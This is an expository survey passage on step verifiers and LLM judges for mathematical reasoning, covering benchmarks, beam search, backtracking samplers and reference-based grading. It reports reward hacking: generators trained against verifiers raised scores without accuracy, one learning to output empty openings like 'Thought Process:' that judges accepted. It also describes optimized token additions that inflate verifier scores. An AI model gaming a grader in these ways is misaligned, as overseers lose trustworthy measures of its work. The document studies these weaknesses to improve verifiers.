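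Stronger generators also made errors that were harder to catch. All three frontier models caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more easily than mistakes by the other two solvers. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect when comparing two generators in their preference experiments. On hard proofs, a verifier that works well may miss more errors once developers upgrade the generator.

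The models tested in Hard2Verify date from 2025 or earlier. If models improve at catching errors as they improve at solving problems, current models should be considerably better verifiers than GPT-5 was. Specialized step verifiers have advanced less on this kind of test. In a September 2026 comparison, Gan and colleagues still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall on ProcessBench, which they attribute to its large-scale training on step labels.

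ProcessBench may be easier than real use. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because fewer than three of up to five experts agreed on them. Those solutions probably included many of the subtlest errors. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts agreed only 48% of the time.

### Deliberate tests of what verifiers respond to

Natural errors show how often a verifier fails but not what misled it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, changed one aspect of a solution or question at a time and measured how the score moved. They started from ProcessBench solutions and used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, whose scores range from 0 to 1. The table gives the average changes:

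| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap the question for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

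The first four changes leave the reasoning intact, and they barely changed the scores. This suggests that neither verifier simply rewards length or a particular choice of words. The other changes should have lowered the scores sharply, but often didn't. An unfounded assumption hardly changed Skywork's scores. Qwen's scores were nearly the same without the question, so it may judge many solutions mainly by whether their steps fit together.

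The result for swapped questions is less clear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalized the mismatch, usually by about 0.8, while Qwen largely kept its high scores. Yet in their own averages, Qwen's scores fell more than Skywork's, and a typical drop of 0.8 is hard to reconcile with Skywork's average of 0.20. It is therefore uncertain which verifier did worse. Either way, an average drop of 0.2 or 0.3 is small for a solution that answers a different question, though some solutions may have started with low scores and had little room to fall.

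Tiwari and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that current step verifiers are "fluency detectors" that respond to how reasoning reads and don't check whether it is valid. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution exactly as fluent, yet Qwen's score for it dropped by 0.85 on average. A verifier that judged only fluency would have given the same score, so Qwen must have compared at least some numbers in the solution with those in the question.

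The rewording tests don't establish the claim either, since all the reworded solutions were still well written. A direct test would compare clumsy but correct reasoning with polished but wrong reasoning. The results support the narrower claim that these verifiers detect some local inconsistencies, such as a number that doesn't match, but are unreliable at judging whether a solution addresses the question and whether its assumptions are justified. Those weaknesses affect ordinary selection, because generators misread questions and make unproved assumptions.

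### Errors that sampling finds and errors that need an optimizer

Tiwari and colleagues also used an optimizer to search for additions of up to 100 tokens that would raise a verifier's score for flawed solutions. They optimized the additions on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, and then tried them on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The table gives the average scores for the longest additions:

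| Verifier | AIME 2024: before / after | AIME 2025: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 / 0.95 | 0.31 / 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.25 |

The smallest verifier failed completely, and the additions worked almost as well on new problems. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores rose only slightly, and Qwen's fell. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that size protected the larger Skywork model and that Qwen's use of the minimum step score made its scores harder to inflate. Three verifiers and eight solutions per test are too few to confirm either explanation. The attack's failures on these two models are also only weak evidence of safety, since a better optimizer might succeed.

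Best-of-N would almost never find such an addition. Even if a generator gave each of its 100 tokens a probability of one in ten, the full sequence would appear about once in 10^100 samples. The errors that matter for ordinary selection appear perhaps once in ten, a hundred or a thousand solutions, such as a misread condition or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify measure these errors most directly. PRMBench's errors fall between these and the adversarial additions, because they look natural but GPT-4o inserted them on purpose.

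Optimized errors matter when the candidates come from something other than plain sampling. A person submitting solutions to an automatic grader might look for ways to raise the score, and training a generator against a verifier also searches far beyond the outputs that sampling reaches. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small generator with only a step verifier's score as the reward, the score rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. So a verifier that chooses well among 100 ordinary samples may be a poor training signal, and a failure in training doesn't show that best-of-100 selection would fail.

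### Training a verifier against an adversary

If a verifier mainly misses errors that look right, one remedy is to train it on more of them. Lightman and colleagues did this by sending convincing wrong solutions to human labelers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) automates the process with two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. One model, the adversary, rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and the other is the verifier.

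The adversary earns +1 if its step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier earns +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for an incorrect one. The two models take turns training, so the errors become harder to catch as the verifier improves. In one example, the adversary began by miscounting the odd faces of a die and later took a plain average where the problem called for a weighted one. Half of the verifier's training data consists of correct steps. The other half comes from current and past versions of the adversary, so that the verifier doesn't forget how to catch older errors.

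A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the reference solution, including its numbers and the order of its operations. This avoids human labeling, but it could mark a valid alternative as wrong and teach the verifier to reject correct but unusual steps.

Juneja and colleagues tested the verifier with four generators on five mathematics benchmarks, using at most five samples per step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest existing step verifier they compared, but the 20 individual results in their paper average about 2.3 points. On OlympiadBench, the gain was between 3.7 and 6.4 points for every generator. On MATH500, which most resembles the training data, the new verifier tied with the older one for one generator and did worse for the other three. Adversarial training therefore seems to help most with unfamiliar problems,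 but it's unclear from tests with so few samples whether the benefit would last with hundreds of candidates.

When Juneja and colleagues varied the sizes of the adversary and the verifier, a larger adversary helped more than a larger verifier. They suggest that a larger adversary exposes the verifier to a wider range of errors. Consistent with this explanation, the trained verifier still repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate. They suspect that their 8-billion-parameter adversary has difficulty generating such errors, which would leave the verifier with few examples to learn from.

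## What happens when a step verifier steers the search?

In best-of-N, a step verifier scores a solution only after the generator has finished it. Verifier-guided search uses the scores earlier, to decide which partial solutions the generator should continue. The most common version is step-level beam search:

1. Draw a set of possible first steps, say 64.
2. Score them with the verifier, keep the best eight and discard the rest.
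3. Have the generator write eight possible next steps for each of those, which gives 64 longer partial solutions.
4. Score these, keep the best eight again, and repeat until the solutions are complete.

The beam width is the number of partial solutions the search keeps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the generator gets each step right half the time. Only about one complete solution in a million would be right, so best-of-N would need around a million candidates. A search with a perfect verifier would need about two attempts per step, or about 40 step attempts in all. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar advantage for beam search that ranks partial answers by the generator's own probabilities, provided the right path is always the most probable one.

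### Mistakes that can't be undone

If the verifier underrates an early step in best-of-N, the candidate stays in the pool, and high scores for its later steps may make up for the error. Beam search drops any partial solution that misses the top eight, along with every solution it would have led to. Once the search has dropped the last correct path, accurate scores on later steps can't recover it.

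The risk of losing every correct path grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 5% chance of losing the last correct path, about 60% of searches still have one after 10 steps, but only about 21% do after 30. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a bound of this form. It also shows why drawing more continuations at each step may not help. As in best-of-N, the extra draws include more wrong candidates that the verifier might overrate.

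A wider beam offers some protection. At width eight, the search loses every correct path only if at least eight wrong paths outscore the best correct one. But Joo and Klabjan's proof assumes that the verifier's random errors are independent. Partial solutions that share an overrated step probably also share its inflated score, so one error could keep several wrong paths in the beam.

Early scores also tend to be the least informative. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured how well scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B predicted whether a solution would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a solution that starts well can still go wrong later. But beam search has to discard most of its paths at the earlier stage.

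### Search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH500, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. Some searches used a step verifier, and others used a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Search and sampling produced the same number of finished solutions, and the researchers compared their coverage, not the accuracy of a final selection.

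With a single finished solution, search with the step verifier was more than 20 percentage points ahead of sampling on GSM8K. It was behind with 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH500, sampling overtook search with the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search with the step verifier ended nearly 30 points behind, even though it drew eight continuations for every path it kept and so generated far more text than sampling did.

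The table shows search's lead over sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean search did worse. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems, the hardest ones, out of the training data.

| MATH500 problems | Value model: 1 / 32 solutions | Step verifier: 1 / 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 / −3.1 | +8.5 / −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 / −6.0 | +18.9 / −24.4 |
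| Level 3 | +21.3 / −15.6 | +12.1 / −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 / −19.3 | +13.5 / −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 / −23.9 | +2.5 / −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 / −25.8 | +8.1 / −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 / −32.8 | +5.0 / −39.1 |

Search lost the most on hard problems, the ones it is meant to help with. On unfamiliar problems, the loss was clearly larger for the value model but only slightly larger for the step verifier. The step verifier may have done worse overall because it was trained on the public Math-Shepherd collection, which Yu and colleagues found to be noisy and missing some labels.

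To locate the errors, the researchers examined failed searches that used the value model, with 64 candidates per step and a beam width of eight. They had the generator complete each partial solution 4 or 16 times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the generator and the problems, the verifier dropped every valid partial solution at some step. In the rest, the generator failed to produce a valid one at some step. The validity test is lenient, because a flawed partial solution can lead to the right answer by luck. Still, the failures were concentrated at steps where few candidates were valid, as expected if the verifier was missing rare good ones.

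### Relying less on the verifier

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to keep more valid paths. One was to choose the eight survivors at random, favoring high scores. A candidate with score v gets a weight of e^(v/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more random. At T = 10, the share of selection stages that kept a valid path rose by 6.1 points on MATH500 and by 11.2 points on the unfamiliar level 5 problems.

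If scores range from 0 to 1, T = 10 makes the best possible candidate only about 10% more likely to be drawn than the worst. So an almost random choice kept a valid path more often than taking the verifier's top eight. This is probably because random picks are spread over different approaches, while the top eight may share the same mistake. The measure is also easy to satisfy, since one valid path among eight is enough. A search that always chose this way would get little guidance from its verifier.

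The other method completes each partial solution once, scores the finished solution with the same verifier, and combines that score with the partial solution's original score. It worked best when the original score had no weight, with gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points. This suggests that the verifier scores finished solutions more accurately than partial ones, but finishing every candidate at every step takes a lot of computation. For both methods, Yu and colleagues report only how often valid paths survived a selection stage, not whether complete searches solved more problems.

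### Does the extra coverage lead to better answers?

Repeated sampling beats search in this comparison only if something other than the step verifier, such as a proof checker or a thorough test suite, can pick out the correct solution. Otherwise, a system might have to use the same verifier to choose among the 32 finished solutions. Brown and colleagues found that coverage can keep growing while the accuracy of the selected answers barely changes, so search could have lower coverage and still return as many correct answers.

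Cinquin and colleagues compared the accuracy of final answers across 23 mathematics benchmarks. On average, best-of-8 was right 72.7% of the time. Beam search with a width of four scored 71.8% or 71.9%, depending on how it used the step scores, and Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a partial solution by completing it and scoring the result, reached 71.2%. These differences weren't statistically significant, but both search methods generated considerably more text than best-of-8. At least one of the eight candidates in best-of-8 was right 79.8% of the time, so a better verifier could also have improved that method.

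Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They ran beam search with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With a step verifier, a beam width of four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When the generator's own confidence replaced the verifier, one generator gained nothing and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. These changes are measured against a single unselected solution, not best-of-N, and widths above four required too much compute to test. The results are consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that guided search helps at small sizes, but they don't show whether the benefit lasts at larger ones.

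Dalal and colleagues also derive a largest useful number of candidates per step, beyond which they expect search to do harm. It is 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is how far correct candidates outscore wrong ones on average and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. For Δ/σ = 2.33, this is about 16. However, their model assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, no matter how many the generator draws, and that the noise is independent and equal for all candidates. Under those assumptions, the top scorer is always more likely to be correct than a random pick. The formula shows roughly when the best wrong candidate starts to outscore the correct one on average, not when search becomes worse than no search.

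### How small errors grow over a long text

A system can also use the verifier to adjust the generator's probabilities instead of keeping only the top scorers. At each step, it picks the next token with a probability proportional to the generator's own probability times the verifier's score for the extended text. If every score equals the true chance that the generator would complete that text acceptably, the system's outputs have exactly the same distribution as the generator's acceptable outputs.

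Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* how a verifier's small errors can compound. In their example, a generator writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no *c*, so a correct sampler would pick *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the verifier is accurate except that its scores are 10% too high for any text ending in *a*. The sampler then picks *a* 52.4% of the time. Because it repeats this error at every letter, a text made of 100 *a*'s becomes about 100 times as likely as it should be. Over 10,000 letters, the average number of *a*'s is nearly five standard deviations too high, so the sampler's distribution of texts hardly overlaps with the correct one.

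Every text in this example is still acceptable, but the errors distort the distribution, which matters if a user wants varied or representative outputs. In another of their examples, the errors also reduce quality. The verifier's score reflects each token one step late, so it doesn't help choose the current token, and the sampler does no better than the unguided generator. But a late score can still show that the previous token was a bad choice, which helps if the sampler can go back.

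### Adding a way back

Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, VGB, can delete the last token as well as add a new one. At each move it assigns these weights:

- For each possible next token, the generator's probability for that token times the verifier's score for the extended text.
- For deleting the last token, the verifier's score for the current text.

It then picks a move with a probability proportional to its weight. (The version they analyze also stays put half the time, for technical reasons.)

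A higher score makes deletion more likely. The true chance of success for a partial text equals the average chance for its extensions, weighted by the generator's probabilities. With accurate scores, the weights for going forward therefore add up to the weight for going back, and the sampler does each half the time. If the current text's score is twice what it should be and the scores of its extensions are accurate, the sampler goes back two times in three. The inflated score also made the sampler more likely to enter this text in the first place, and in the long run the two effects cancel out.

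Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the mix of finished texts gets as close as desired to the correct one if every score for a partial text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the scores for finished texts are exact. For a text of H tokens, this takes on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. The H² arises because the sampler wanders back and forth, and a walk that is equally likely to go either way needs about 10,000 moves to get 100 steps from its start. The sampler may also stop on an unfinished text and have to run again, which can add another factor of H, although a modified version avoids this.

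Both conditions are hard to meet in mathematical reasoning. Step verifiers often give high scores to wrong steps that look right. If a partial solution has a one in 1,000 chance of success and the verifier gives it 0.9, the score is off by a factor of 900, and the guarantee allows for more than 600 billion times as many moves. The sampler may be much faster than this upper limit, but the guarantee is no longer useful in practice. And if a learned verifier also scores the finished solutions, backtracking can't correct its errors there. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that only requires scores to be accurate on average. It shows that most good outputs keep a reasonable share of the probability they should have, and another method such as best-of-N must then find the best one.

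The experiments used small tasks, none of which involved mathematical reasoning. With a trained verifier on the a, b and c task, VGB stayed closer to the correct mix than the forward-only sampler, and its advantage grew with length. When a language model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB's error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for the forward-only sampler. The two samplers were about equal in the variety of test cases and the types of object used. VGB also produced more coherent English sentences without the letter "e", as rated by GPT-4o-mini. It generally needed more computation. The practical version also stops at the first finished text, which the proof doesn't cover.

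*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outputs, which a generator produces by gradually removing noise. In its simulations, larger verifier errors slowed the sampler but barely changed its final accuracy.

### Do newer systems have the same problem?

Recent search methods are still affected by verifier errors, especially outside the verifier's training domain. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier on five benchmarks. The verifier's training problems came from MATH, so the other four benchmarks were further from its training data. Beam search had a width of five, with five continuations per path.

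| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no verifier | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 56.2% |
| Beam search, top path | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Beam search, vote over final paths | 78.4% | 41.1% | 62.1% | 46.7% | 56.6% |
| Fadeeva and colleagues' method | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% |

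On the three benchmarks outside mathematics, beam search did worse than a single unchecked solution. Larger budgets made it even worse on samples of 100 problems from OlympiadBench and ScienceQA, but it remained competitive on MATH.

Dropped paths don't explain all of this. On ScienceQA, a majority vote over the beam's final paths raised accuracy from 44.8% to 62.1%, so correct answers were often still in the beam when the search ended, but the final selection missed them.

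Fadeeva and colleagues also note that a step verifier may give a high score to a step that only restates the problem. When they instead ranked paths by a prediction of eventual success, beam search generated 38% less text and reached 64.8% on ScienceQA without a vote.

Their own method draws one next step at a time, without ranking paths, and accepts it with a probability that rises with both scores. If it rejects five in a row, it picks one of the five at random, favoring higher scores. It builds five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote, so an overrated step in one solution can't displace the others. The method never goes back to change an accepted step, so small errors could still build up as in Rohatgi and colleagues' example, but these solutions average only about 3 to 11 steps.

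Joo and Klabjan keep beam search but penalize similar paths. They choose the set of paths that maximizes total score minus B√S, where S adds up the similarity of every pair in the set, including each path with itself, and B reflects how unreliable the scores seem. The penalty is 2B for two identical paths and about 1.4B for two unrelated ones, so a near copy needs a higher score to be chosen. On MATH500, this improved on ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points across two generators and two budgets. The paper's headline gains of 17% to 35% are relative, and they come largely from contests with 30 problems, where a few extra correct answers can double a low score.

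A search that can backtrack still needs a good verifier. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) describes a tree search that can return to earlier steps. When a general language model replaced the specialized step verifier, scores fell substantially for every method in the comparison.

Other systems revise solutions after the generator has written them. The one in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) checks a solution's key claims in order and rewrites the reasoning from the first one that fails. It improved accuracy in the paper's experiments, but it guarantees correctness only if the checks of individual claims are reliable and the claims cover everything that matters. If the verifier accepts a false claim early on, the system keeps the error and revises only what comes after it. The system may also rewrite a correct solution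 if the verifier rejects a true claim.

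## Do reference answers keep a verifier honest?

A verifier could easily avoid many of the errors described so far if it had the correct answer. Developers have reference answers, meaning known correct answers, for many questions. They use them to judge candidates, to label training data for verifiers, and to test a verifier before relying on it.

When a user asks a new question, however, there is no reference answer. If there were one, the system could return it without generating any candidates. A verifier therefore mostly can't use references when selecting an output. People can use them only beforehand, to improve the verifier or detect a bad one.

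The accuracy of reference-based judging still matters for selection. This judging produces the right-or-wrong labels used to train outcome reward models and most of the accuracy figures used to compare verifiers, so its errors affect both.

### How much does a reference help a judge?

A simple program can tell whether two numbers are equal, but programs struggle to compare other kinds of answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,000 questions from mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each question has a reference answer, one correct response and one wrong response, which human annotators had checked. The judge decides whether each response is correct, so guessing would score 50%. Math-verify, a widely used program that compares mathematical answers by fixed rules, judged 85.6% of responses correctly when the answer was a number but only 51.6% when it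 was text.

Language models handled text much better. To find out how much the reference contributed, Yan and colleagues also ran the judges without it:

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

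Most judges were 5 to 19 percentage points less accurate without the reference. Qwen3-1.7B with the reference was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-235B without it, even though the larger model has well over 100 times as many parameters. Comparing two answers is much easier than working out which one is right. The smallest model gained nothing from the reference. It did worse than guessing with or without it, possibly because it often failed to give a usable verdict.

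Learned reward models, which score responses without a reference, were also often wrong on these questions, ranking the correct response above the wrong one on 62% to 78% of them, where chance would give 50%. That range is closer to the accuracy a selection system would have at inference than the 90% or more that judges reach with the reference.

When judges had the reference answer, many of their mistakes were rejections of correct answers written in a different form, such as the right values in a different order or an expression that matched the reference only after simplification. A verifier trained on these verdicts learns to reject correct answers that look unusual.

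The results were much worse on VerifyBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. 709 of the responses are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, and the best judges reached 87.9%. Llama-4-Scout scored only 48.5%, but it was one of the five judges used to select the set, and at least two of those five had misjudged each response. Yan and colleagues observe that larger models tended to accept wrong answers.

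### References for questions with no single right answer

For an open-ended request, such as a summary or a letter, a reference can only be an example of a good response. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether such examples, written by GPT-4o, help models judge responses. They gave 11 open models pairs of responses and measured how often each model preferred the same one as human annotators.

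With a standard prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time. Adding the reference to a prompt of the same family raised this to 74.0%. The best prompt, which reached 79.1%, told the judge to check facts against the reference, note how the reference meets the request, and mark down material that goes beyond it. A similar prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so most of the gain came from combining the reference with instructions for using it.

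Weaker judges gained the most from references. Llama 3 8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o gained little from references it had written itself, scoring 86.9% without them and 87.6% with them. These results make sense if a reference helps mainly by giving the judge knowledge it lacks.

Better references may help strong judges too, but the evidence is limited. On a set of 319 deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert improved 23 of the references. That is a gain of about five correct judgments. The expert edited references only for pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its accuracy on those pairs could hardly have fallen.

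A system could in principle request a reference from a stronger model for any new question at inference, but it would often be simpler to return the stronger model's response. Such references are more useful for selecting training data. Shi and colleagues had small generators write five responses to each of 60,000 instructions, compare every pair with the help of a reference from DeepSeek-V3, and learn to prefer the best of the five to the worst. The references cost about $40 in total. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare responses with GPT-4's own, the generator based on Llama 3 8B scored 73.1%, compared with 67.5% when it had judged its training responses without references.

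References might also lead a judge to penalize a response that is good in a different way, because the best prompt discourages content that the reference lacks. Agreement between judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% with references. Much of that increase is real improvement, since agreement with people rose too. But judges that share a reference can also share its mistakes, so polling several of them offers less protection against error.

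### Judges that accept an empty reply

A judge given a reference answer can still accept a reply that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run failed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter generator, using Qwen2.5-72B to compare its answers with references. The generator's replies shrank to a few words. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its replies consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all its replies.

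The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten replies with no content. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the other six were openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The prompt for general-purpose judges told them to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the false positive rate, averaged over the ten replies:

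| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

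The two large open models accepted most of the empty replies. The strongest judges, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, accepted about 1% on the multi-subject questions, but neither was reliable on every kind of question. o1 did worst on grade-school problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on competition mathematics, where it accepted a blank space as the answer to more than half of the MATH and AIME problems.

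A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it will accept empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B was right 92.4% of the time on VerifyBench when given reference answers, yet it accepted two-thirds of the empty replies. VerifyBench uses real attempts at the questions, so it doesn't test how a judge treats a reply that makes no attempt.

Ordinary sampling rarely produces a reply that is just a colon, so the weakness matters most in training, where a generator can learn to exploit it. It could also spoil training data that developers select by rejection sampling on very hard problems. Suppose a generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and breaks off after an opening phrase once in 100. In 10,000 replies, about 10 are correct and 100 are broken off. A judge that accepts 80% of the broken-off replies and makes no other mistakes keeps 80 of them and all 10 correct ones, so eight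 out of nine selected examples are broken-off replies.

### Does the judge solve the question instead of comparing?

Zhao and colleagues suspect that some judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference instead of the reply. Suppose the question asks for 7 × 8, the reference is 56 and the reply is only a colon. A judge that calculates 56 accepts the reply because its own answer matches the reference. The researchers sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this, but rarely saw it in other models.

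The best evidence for this explanation comes from removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge with nothing to solve. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Asking judges to reason before answering gives them more opportunity to solve the question, and it sometimes raised the false positive rate sharply. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

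Solving the question instead of comparing answers may be only one of several reasons judges go wrong. If judges go wrong by solving the question, they should accept more empty replies on easy questions than on hard ones. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 all had higher rates on GSM8K than on AIME, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse, and Llama 3 70B accepted 89.1% of empty replies to AIME problems, though a model of its generation could solve few of them. On NaturalReasoning, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 50.1% of empty replies when it wasn't shown the question. Reasoning also lowered the rate for some judges, such as Llama 3 8B on MATH, where it fell from 85.6% to 42.5%.

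Judges can also disregard the reference when the reply does contain an answer. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) describes a Mistral 7B judge that rejected the name Hermann Müller, although it was the reference answer, and justified this with invented history. In another case, a judge accepted January 1, 2023 as the date of the latest game between two American football teams. The reference date was November 24, 2024, but the judge wrote that the dates matched.

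For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt. This is less suitable for open-ended questions, where the judge may need the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. The researchers tested this prompt only on empty replies, so their results don't show whether it makes judges worse at recognizing correct answers.

### Retraining the judge

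Another remedy is to train the judge on replies that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 judged answers from an earlier project. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only its first sentence, and labeled that sentence as wrong. These sentences typically just state what the solution needs to find. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data.

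| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any reply and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the original data only | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the added first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training as a judge removed most of the weakness, and the new examples removed most of what remained without making the judge noticeably worse at its normal work. The judge trained with them agreed with human annotators about as well as the one trained without them, and scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, compared with 95.0%. On VerifyBench-Hard it scored 84.4%, level with GPT-4o at 84.3%. GPT-4o scored only 72.6% on that benchmark in Yan and colleagues' tests, so the results seem to depend heavily on the prompt or the model version.

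None of the ten test replies appeared in the training data, but the judge had been trained on 20,000 similar sentences. Zhao and colleagues note that they didn't test phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a final check. They also found new phrases easily by searching for sentences similar to the original ones. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", for half of the GSM8K problems.

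The newest judge in these tests dates from May 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. Greater ability alone may not fix the problem. If judges go wrong by solving the question themselves instead of comparing the answer with the reference, a stronger model can make that mistake on more questions unless it is also better at sticking to the comparison.

### Step labels from continuations

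Reference answers also supply the automatic labels that many step verifiers learn from. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Math-Shepherd as labeling each step by its potential to lead to a correct answer. A model finishes the solution several times from that step, and the label is either the share of final answers that match the reference or "correct" if at least one matches.

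A wrong step can earn a good label if the model later corrects the error, if a second mistake cancels it, or if it doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the question is whether 7 × 8 is even, and a step gives the product as 54. Because 54 is also even, every continuation can still reach the correct answer.

Drawing more continuations doesn't fix this. Suppose a continuation from a wrong step in an easy problem reaches the right answer 20% of the time, while one from a correct step in a hard problem does so only 5% of the time. If one success is enough, the chances of labeling each step as correct are:

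| Step | 8 continuations | 32 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, easy problem | 83% | 99.9% |
| Correct step, hard problem | 34% | 81% |

The procedure marks most of the correct steps as wrong when it uses few continuations, and nearly all the wrong steps as correct when it uses many. Scoring each step by the share of its continuations that succeed avoids an all-or-nothing label, but the wrong step still scores higher (0.20) than the correct one (0.05). A stronger model would solve the hard problem more often, but it would probably also recover more often from wrong steps in the easy one.

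The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations from each of ten steps produces 80 partial solutions for one training example. OmegaPRM, a later method, reduces the work by using binary search to find the first error. It tests a middle step, then searches the later half if continuations from that step still succeed and the earlier half if they don't. For 16 steps, this takes about four tests. But if the model can recover from an error, the search may move past it and identify a later step as the first error or find no error.

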